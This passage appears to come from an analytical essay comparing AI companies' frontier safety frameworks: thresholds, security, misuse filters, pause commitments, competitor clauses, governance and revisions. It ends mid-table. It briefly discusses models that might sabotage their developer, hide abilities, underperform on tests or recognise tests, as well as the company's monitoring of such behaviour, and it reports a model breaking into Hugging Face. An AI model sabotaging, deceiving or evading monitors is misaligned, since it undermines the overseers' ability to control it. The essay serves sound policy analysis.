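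Several companies specify security measures for dangerous models but leave them open for the most dangerous ones. OpenAI lists six groups of practices for models rated "High", such as access management and auditing, but has yet to specify controls for "Critical" ones. Microsoft promises encrypted weights and protection against most cybercrime groups at its "High" level. For "Critical" models, it says requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Meta promises protections against hacking at its high level, but at its critical level it promises them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

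G42 sets four security levels based on the type of attacker each should resist, with the highest meant to withstand concerted, state-supported theft attempts. Magic promises security measures based on RAND's recommendations if its models become proficient in the dangerous capabilities it tracks.

### Safeguards against misuse

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set seven criteria for safeguards on a model that crossed its first weapons threshold. One required testing to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. In October 2024, Anthropic also published a non-binding plan with four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that block text in real time, slower monitoring of conversations, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks.

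In version 3.4, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the AI models it trained to screen requests and answers. This promise is useful because anyone with access to both the old and new filters could test it by running the same attacks on each.

Microsoft's safeguards must instead keep a model's risk at "medium", and Meta's must reduce it to "moderate" where possible. Amazon promises to repeat its evaluations with the safeguards switched on. These companies can at least use the same test before and after adding safeguards, though they define their target levels in words rather than numbers.

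Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards rather than specifying them in advance. OpenAI describes a procedure for choosing a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold", but its framework doesn't set the thresholds. Google DeepMind lists measures that its safeguards "may include" and requires a safety case showing that they are adequate. Magic gives refusals and output monitoring as examples of what it "might employ", and promises to publish the full set later.

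In the versions SaferAI scored, only xAI gives a numerical target for how well its misuse safeguards must work, a limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted questions. A single number wouldn't be enough. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers from a model built by Tarn, the invented company, and Tarn's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. The attacker needs about 500 requests to get them, so the filter makes the attack ten times slower but doesn't prevent it. If Tarn also has a 2% chance of closing the account after each blocked request, the chance that one account survives 450 blocks is 0.98^450, or about 1 in 9,000. The attacker can open new accounts, so Tarn would also need a target for detecting those.

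Tarn already tests its filters, so it could also publish a target for the whole system, such as how many weeks the system must withstand a skilled team's attempts to extract a complete set of instructions.

### Showing that a model won't act against its developer

Filters and locks are designed mainly for human attackers. If a company is worried that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, it needs evidence about how the model behaves when nobody appears to be checking.

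Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set the clearest duty. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3.4 splits this duty into a promise and a recommendation. Anthropic promises to describe its models' tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports. The demand for a "strong argument" that models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage is now a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee.

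Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the harm expected from known problems is low, and that a severe, pervasive problem nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this last claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately set up adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

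The combined strength of these pieces of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. It then gets two pieces of evidence, each five times likelier if the model is safe. If they are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. If both come from tests that the model recognised as tests, the second adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 5%, or higher if the first is worthless too. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

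Other companies promise less. Google DeepMind has two illustrative levels. The second begins when monitoring a model's outputs, including its written reasoning, can no longer rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control. For models that could accelerate AI research, the company requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release. The internal requirement matters because a model working inside the company has the best opportunities for sabotage.

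OpenAI treats models undermining safeguards and underperforming on tests as research categories, so neither has a threshold that triggers required safeguards. xAI trains its models to be honest and adds an instruction not to deceive users. These measures are specific, but a model that intended to deceive people could ignore the instruction. Stelling and colleagues call the industry's safeguards against loss of control vastly underdeveloped. They found that companies usually describe open research directions instead of safeguards.

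### When companies promise to stop

The table compares what seven companies have promised to do when safeguards fall short. It uses the clauses METR quotes, except for Anthropic's version 3.4. A dash means METR quotes no such clause, though the company may still have one.

| Company and version | Development | Deployment | Withdrawal of a released model | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | Halt at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards | None at "High" until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | – | "halt", "do not deploy" |
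| Anthropic, 2.2, May 2025 | Pause training of equally or more capable models until security meets the standard | Stronger restrictions if interim measures fail | Replace it with a less capable model | "will" |
| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Same | – | "will" in those scenarios, otherwise "would strongly consider" |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | Examples of when continuing is acceptable, but no explicit halt | Only after approval of a safety case | Safeguards "may be updated" | "will be deemed" acceptable |
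| Meta, 1.1, July 2025 | Stop at critical if it can't reduce the risk | No release at high | – | "will stop", "do not release" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk | Same | Unclear | "will pause" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | – | None until safeguards are adequate | – | "will not deploy" |
| xAI, August 2025 | – | Two benchmark limits | – | Neither "will" nor "may" |

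Stelling and colleagues complain that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. Most of the verbs in these clauses are firm, though, and it is the conditions that leave companies discretion. Microsoft "will pause" if it finds a risk it can't "sufficiently" mitigate, but it decides what is sufficient. Amazon's condition depends on whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks, so either company can keep its promise by setting a low standard for mitigation.

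OpenAI's rule for halting development has a different gap. Read literally, the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet a critical standard, and specifying safeguards takes less time than building them. OpenAI also requires safeguards during the development of any "Critical" model, so the two clauses together are stricter than the first alone. The situation they cover is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI judged in 2026 that a model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

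Meta promises to pause if a model appears to uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios. It then investigates whether something else would still prevent the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. If so, Meta updates its framework with new scenarios and reassesses the model, which could end up at a lower risk level. Correcting an unrealistic threat scenario is sensible, but Meta does so when it already has a finished model and therefore an obvious incentive to find such a barrier.

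Google DeepMind describes when a model's risk "will be deemed" acceptable, but does not quite promise to stop. It introduces the conditions with "for example", so a model that meets none of them might still qualify on other grounds. Its duty on external deployment is firmer, because a governance body must approve the safety case before release.

The biggest gap in the table is the lack of commitments to withdraw a model after release. Testers can miss an ability that users discover months later, when a promise not to release the model no longer helps. Only Anthropic's version 2.2 explicitly promises to withdraw a model, and it lets the company try interim measures first. Version 3.4 drops that promise, along with the company's unilateral commitment to pause. A model can't be withdrawn if anyone can download its weights, so a company that releases weights needs to be much surer beforehand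 that the model is safe.

### How competitors can change the duty

Four of these companies let their competitors' behaviour affect what they owe.

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

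Google DeepMind's clause has fewer conditions. The company can treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities", without showing that those models are secure. It could therefore meet this test while protecting its model weights badly, if all its competitors did the same.

Meta's clause is part of its threshold, in the ambiguous phrase "uniquely enable". If the phrase means that a rival's equally capable model keeps Meta's model below the critical level, Meta never takes on a duty that it could later relax.

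A footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contained a clause like OpenAI's. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

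Version 3.4 moves competitors from an exception in a footnote into the commitment itself. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two scenarios, both involving models that cross its automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must match them.

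These conditions are hard to meet. The first scenario requires that no rival be close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the delay commitment for that scenario will seldom apply. The commitment for the second scenario doesn't apply if even one rival is careless.

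Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. If it relies on competitors to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic had used this argument, which they might not be able to see under Google DeepMind's clause.

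### The argument for competitor clauses

Anthropic makes the case most fully in its introduction to version 3.4. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers, whichever company causes it.
2. If one company stops, the others will continue and soon build models just as capable.
3. Some of them will have weaker safeguards, and those developers will set the pace.
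4. The company that stopped will lose its ability to do leading safety research and influence the others.
5. So stopping alone may leave the world no safer, or make it more dangerous, and a company shouldn't promise to do it unconditionally.

The claim about total risk is hard to dispute, but one company's restraint can still help, depending on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so if a rival's unprotected model is just as good, closing Tarn's achieves little. Loss of control is different, because each company's model could go wrong separately. If Tarn and two other companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the total is about 3%. If Tarn stops and the others don't change, it falls to about 2%. The competitor argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for a model that might sabotage its own developer.

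The argument also treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. Suppose Tarn and two competitors each block 99% of harmful requests, and then one competitor cuts its filter to 90%. Attackers move to that company. Tarn can argue that its own filter hardly matters and lower it to 91%, which is still better than that competitor's. The remaining competitor does the same, and each lets through nine times as many harmful requests as before.

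The company that started this might later want to go back to 99%. But attackers could move to Tarn, so the company could also argue that its own filter hardly matters. All three companies would be right that their own contribution is small, and they would all stay near 90%. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other developer wouldn't prevent this, because Tarn satisfies it at 91%. Its requirement not to increase overall risk would help only if OpenAI considered how competitors might respond to its decision.

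In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suggests that stopping alone is a bad bet for a careful company that thinks rapid AI development has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and only 60% in anyone else's. This holds if racing doesn't change either figure. If the company has an even chance of finishing first, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% for stopping. But if its participation makes everyone hurry and cuts both figures by 15 points, racing gives only 55%, and stopping is better. Nobody knows the size of that effect, so the argument can't settle the matter by itself.

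Anthropic has since shown that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is a significant delay if rivals are only months behind, but it doesn't tell us whether Anthropic would accept a delay of a year.

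Restraint might also change what rivals do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort is serious before negotiating an international slowdown. But if China seems determined to race regardless, even he would resume research, as slowly as possible without losing.

That is a reasonable argument against promising to stop forever whatever anyone else does, but a much weaker one for lowering safeguards, which OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote allow. A company that keeps a good misuse filter may lose some customers, but it can still train models, do safety research and influence its rivals.

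### Who makes the decision

Since so many of these duties depend on words like "adequate", it matters who gets to apply them.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend better safeguards or different conditions for release, but leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can act without the group, so the group can't block a release by refusing to give an opinion. OpenAI's board can review and reverse the decision, but if it does so after a release, it can't undo what has already happened.

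Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive, also checks major contracts against the policy and interprets its wording. Stelling and colleagues found that only three other companies, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, mention even a related role. The remaining eight scored zero for an executive risk officer.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. If a comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. This is the best check on a competitor clause in any of the frameworks, because it takes the final decision away from the executives who want to use the clause. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the role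 is major.

The Trust has less power over the policy. The board consults the Trust before approving changes, but the Trust cannot veto them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the company's models and reviews their safety. Despite its name, it is a committee of senior managers, and it is the reason for G42's high mark from SaferAI. At Naver, the decision can go up to the board of directors. Directors are more independent of the product teams than managers are, but they depend on staff to tell them that something is wrong. Internal auditors could give a board a second account of what happened, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them.

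## How companies revised their frameworks

The people who apply a framework can usually also rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on risk, also propose changes to the policy. Some rewriting is necessary because rules written for chatbots in 2023 don't fit the agents that companies are building in 2026. The Seoul commitments allow changes as long as the company makes them publicly and gives reasons.

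A company that is about to miss a target can change the target instead. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. They warn that when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons for a revision, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker promise.

### Clarifying, adapting and weakening a promise

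Suppose Tarn, the invented company that fears an attack on a waterworks, has promised not to release a model until a filter brings its testers' success rate below 10%. Tarn *clarifies* the promise if it adds that it will calculate the rate over at least 200 attempts, because the requirement stays the same but leaves less room for argument. If Tarn builds a more realistic replica network on which every attack is harder, a 6% limit might give the same protection as 10% did, so changing the limit to 6% *adapts* the promise. Tarn *weakens* the promise if it adds "where commercially practicable", because it may then release a model that it previously had to hold back, even though the model is no less dangerous.

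Companies rarely call a change a weakening, so their own descriptions are poor evidence of whether a revision weakened a framework. Applying the old and new versions to the same facts is more useful. For example, if testers succeed 12% of the time, Tarn can't release the model under its original promise but can under the weakened one. This comparison requires only the two documents, provided the old one is still available.

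A company can better support its claim that it is adapting its framework if it cites new evidence about the danger or a better test. A company that cites cost or competitors may have a good reason, but it concedes that it now promises less. A change made shortly before an obligation falls due also deserves more suspicion than one made years earlier. If a company keeps clarifying its rules, some of the clarifications should go against it. If each were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would favour the company only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Two in a row would do so a quarter of the time, so two favourable clarifications prove little.

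### xAI's draft and its finished text

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and the finished text in August.

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the model by outside testers (red-teaming) | Included | Dropped |
| Verb | "would" | "may" |
| Specific capability thresholds | Included | Removed |

xAI changed "would" to "may", which made promises discretionary. No discovery about AI could justify that change, so it is hard to see as anything but a weakening.

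xAI's removal of the capability thresholds is harder to judge. The company might have learned over six months that the thresholds in its draft didn't work. The finished text's numerical limits on answers to restricted questions and on lying under pressure don't replace them, because neither limit measures what a model could do if it stopped refusing. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

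xAI was free to change a draft. But the draft had counted as publishing in time for the Paris summit, so xAI got credit for a stronger document than the one it adopted.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is more mixed.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated AI research | A figure of "2x" | No figure | Less specific |
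| Cyberattack | Separate thresholds | One merged threshold | Unclear |
| Who decides | Named councils | An unnamed function | Less specific |
| Security | No comparison with competitors | May match "other models with similar capabilities" | Weaker |
| Manipulation and misalignment | Less coverage | Illustrative or exploratory levels | Broader |

Removing "2x" makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Google DeepMind has crossed the threshold. Someone who learned that research was going 2.2 times as fast could have said under version 2.0 that the company had passed its own figure, but under version 3.0 would have to argue about what "substantially" means. The new threshold isn't necessarily more lenient, since Google DeepMind could decide that a 1.5-fold acceleration is already substantial and act sooner than before. Anthropic and OpenAI both still use a number in their equivalent thresholds,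 so setting one is possible.

Google DeepMind merged its earlier cyber thresholds into one. This weakened the framework if some models that met only one of the old thresholds don't meet the new one, because those models would no longer count as dangerous on cyber grounds. Otherwise, the merger only simplified the framework. A company could clarify which is the case with a sentence in a change log.

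When a reorganisation makes the name of a council in a framework out of date, which can happen within months, the company should update the name rather than remove it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and asked the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Google DeepMind now covers more dangers, and the institute rightly lists the coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as progress. But the company promises less than before about some of the dangers it already covered.

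### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and called it a beta. In April 2025, it replaced the beta with version 2, which has a change log and gives reasons for the main changes.

| Subject | 2023 beta | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "Critical" if "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" | "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" |
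| Autonomy | One category | Self-improvement tracked closely, the rest moved to research |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Moved to research |
| Risk levels | Included "low" and "medium" | Only "High" and "Critical" |

OpenAI's split of the autonomy category looks like a real adaptation. The company argues that a model that speeds up AI research poses a different danger from one that copies itself across the internet, and that the two need different tests. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels because, it says, they played no part in its work.

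Persuasion is harder to classify. The beta put a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests at the top risk level. Version 2 has no threshold for persuasion, so by that comparison the promise is weaker. OpenAI explains in its change log that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not meet its criteria for severe harm. However, the same change log lists those criteria as new, so OpenAI excluded persuasion using a standard it introduced in the same revision.

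*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation no longer being a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but didn't think this let OpenAI "off the hook". He also quoted an assessment generated by OpenAI's o3 model, which described the argument for removing persuasion as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring it at least as a research category. OpenAI brought manipulation back a year later, in its separate document for regulators.

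According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revision strengthened the requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly disagrees. It praises version 2 for a more sensible structure and for covering misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the text "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism of the safeguards sections seems right to me, because OpenAI explained its procedure better but didn't say how good a safeguard has to be.

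### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that none of its models were "Critical" and that it expected to update the framework again before any reached that level. On 18 August 2026, after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and another approached the "Critical" cyber threshold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives no date for a new text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the plan as a rewrite, which is more than OpenAI promised.

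Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in a post that its Astra model had crossed the threshold. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the update OpenAI had expected to make first hadn't arrived. OpenAI broke no rule, since it had not promised the update, but it had written its statement about the update for this very situation.

OpenAI changed its working rules without waiting for the framework. Its August post describes monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

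These rules are more exact than most of version 2, but their status is weaker. OpenAI presents them in a blog post as its "current implementation" and could change them without revising the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 November it published another post about its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December, so outsiders have to piece its rules together from a text written for weaker models, a document for regulators and several blog posts.

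### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, more often than any other company covered here is known to have. Its early changes show that it can be hard to tell whether a revision adapts a policy or weakens it, even when the company gives reasons.

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer automatically requires them. Anthropic made this change because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had described, called for stronger safeguards. This reason concerns risk, so the change is at least arguably an adaptation. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise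 to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, citing "unnecessary complexity". The old promise guaranteed that the tests would exist before anyone needed them. Anthropic replaced it with a promise to reconsider the thresholds at each upgrade, which guarantees less.

Version 2.2 changed one footnote about AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for the protections it applies to models that could help people with basic training build weapons. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have lasting access to the systems that handle model weights or can request access. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that those few didn't much affect the level of risk.

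Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a marked-up copy. But the revision took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3, so the standard became easier to meet just as Anthropic first had to meet it. The argument about risk may still be correct, but the timing is a reason to want more evidence for it than a short changelog note.

### What changed in version 3

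Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The table compares the last version before 3.0 with the current one.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training" | "would strongly consider pausing" | Weaker |
| Baseline for help with known weapons | "2023-level online resources" | None | Less specific |
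| Reports that staff broke the policy | Will "periodically release information" | "may provide public notice" | Weaker |
| Telling the US government | "will notify" it when a model needs stronger protections | No such promise | Weaker |
| Publishing a new version | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on its effective date" | Slightly weaker |
| Overall risk | Summaries when it deploys a model | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, including riskier internal models | Stronger |
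| Future safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | Public Roadmap with concrete goals | More specific, not binding |

The change in the first row caused most of the argument. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the version's biggest change. But the commitment was explicit for ASL-3, where Anthropic had written that it would pause training until its security met the standard. It had never written an equivalent clause for higher levels, so readers relied on the general pledge at the front of the policy "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

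The pledge also had an exception, which grew broader over time. GovAI traces it to the first policy, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's published list of notable changes for version 2.0 omits this, though it was one of the more important changes of that year.

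Version 3 of Anthropic's framework made competitors' behaviour part of the main commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and might lower it if others did less, but now starts from a lower level and will raise it if others do more or if it has a clear lead. The starting level matters because it applies whenever nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether its competitor scenarios apply.

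Other changes received less attention. GovAI points out that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from its policy, and the new version doesn't explain why. Anthropic also dropped its baseline for known weapons, which compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023, giving both up to a year. Nothing about the danger seems to require removing this comparison, and without it, nobody can say how much help counts as significant.

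Some of these losses have partial replacements. Anthropic handles its legal duties to governments in separate documents, and it promises to discuss in each Risk Report any cases where its safeguards departed from what it had described. Staff can now report a breach to any of several people, including an executive who doesn't work for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Anthropic's reasons

The argument about competitors was only one of Anthropic's reasons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic assessed how each of its original hopes for the policy had turned out.

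Anthropic's safety framework worked in some ways. It pushed the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, because Anthropic couldn't launch certain models without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the idea.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed one, and had hoped to use that to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

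Anthropic also says that governments moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that the protections required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites RAND, which describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

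GovAI adds that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a strong motive to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Later events fit this argument. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement burdened the company much less than it would have under the old policy, and therefore also achieved less.

These reasons are honest, and giving them is better than the silence around some other companies' changes. But most of them are about what is feasible. Only the ambiguity of the tests has much to do with the danger itself, and under version 2.2 that ambiguity was a reason for more caution, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. Being unable to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger is smaller. By the standard set out above, the change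 to the pause commitment is therefore a weakening, and Karnofsky comes close to admitting this in his description of it.

The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic removed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work two weeks after conceding that it was getting harder to rule out. Anthropic probably wasn't avoiding an expensive requirement, since it already had ASL-3 security in place and had voluntarily begun publishing sabotage risk reports. The change to the next threshold is more troubling. Under version 2.2, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress required at least enough security to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 kept roughly the same threshold but made that level of security an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic met the threshold less than nine months later. Under the old text, it would probably have had to build the stronger security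 first, stop, or publicly invoke its exception.

### The debate over version 3

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two researchers at GovAI, changed their minds about the new policy while analysing it. They were rather negative at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and did not expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk while justifying a release.

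They became more positive mainly because they think the Risk Reports and the Roadmap make Anthropic more transparent. They were also less worried than others about the lost commitment, since they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the exception had always made the commitment conditional. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add something in return. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on an exception has a motive to argue that its contribution to the risk is small even when it isn't.

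This is persuasive as a comparison of those options, but Anthropic had others. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of very capable models. It could also have kept an unconditional commitment to pause for the dangers where one company stopping on its own helps most, such as a model that might sabotage its developer.

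The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, calling the retreat from pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism fits the effect of the changes, because a promise that a company can replace whenever it becomes hard to keep gives little assurance in the situations it was written for. But the phrase also suggests some deception, and the four companies differed in how openly they made their changes. Anthropic published the old text, the new text and a long explanation.

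GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. That may still happen, but it can't explain the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind described above, which came five to ten months before version 3. The new policy could also lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, though Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

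### The small changes since

Three of the four amendments Anthropic has made to its framework since February changed a threshold, and two of those changed the same one. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that the threshold referred to the pace of progress.

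Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, which is fair, but it chose the reading that a model would probably meet later. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, for example, doubling their productivity speeds up progress by only about 41%, and they would have to become four times as productive to double it. Nobody knows the true relationship, but Anthropic agrees that doubling the inputs doesn't necessarily double the progress.

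In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed another question that had come up in discussion, which was whether AI has caused a dramatic acceleration if AI tools double the rate of progress but only make up for a chip shortage that would have halved it. Anthropic decided that it hasn't, since the overall pace is unchanged. By then, Anthropic had also stopped using the 2018–2024 average as its baseline. The new comparison includes the fastest extended period of progress it has seen without much help from AI, which may well be faster than that average.

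All three choices make the threshold harder to reach. If each choice had been equally likely to make it easier or harder, all three would make it harder one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a slant. Anthropic's November announcement is better evidence against a slant, because the company declared that it had reached the threshold after making it harder to reach.

Other amendments strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power to request outside reviews, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports. But version 3.4 also narrowed employees' access to the complete reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. How it chooses those employees matters because they are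 the people who could object if Anthropic redacted too much from the public version.

### The Roadmap and its archive

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of binding promises about future safeguards. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" and not as hard commitments. The goals include the work on security, logging and misuse filters that Anthropic's automated research threshold calls for, as well as policy proposals that become stricter as risks rise.

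Anthropic may change the goals in its Roadmap, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't reach them. It also keeps past Roadmaps online, which helps readers check whether it keeps that promise. For example, if a company plans to finish a filter by June but in May changes the date to December, someone who reads only the new version will think the company is on schedule. Comparing it with the old version shows the six-month delay, so readers can ask for an explanation.

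By 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals. It had launched its research projects on unusually strong security, and it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was a demanding test. Launching a project is much easier than finishing one, though Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Nobody outside the company can judge an internal report or confirm that it exists. GovAI notes that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

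### Later revisions elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, had published fuller frameworks or updates as American and European legal deadlines approached. It credits Meta with provisions on loss of control, which version 1.1 of Meta's framework lacked, so Meta has evidently broadened its coverage since July 2025. The reviewers still judged such efforts "entirely inadequate". METR was still quoting Microsoft's and Amazon's original February 2025 frameworks in December 2025.

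### What outsiders can learn from each kind of disclosure

| What the company publishes | Example | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
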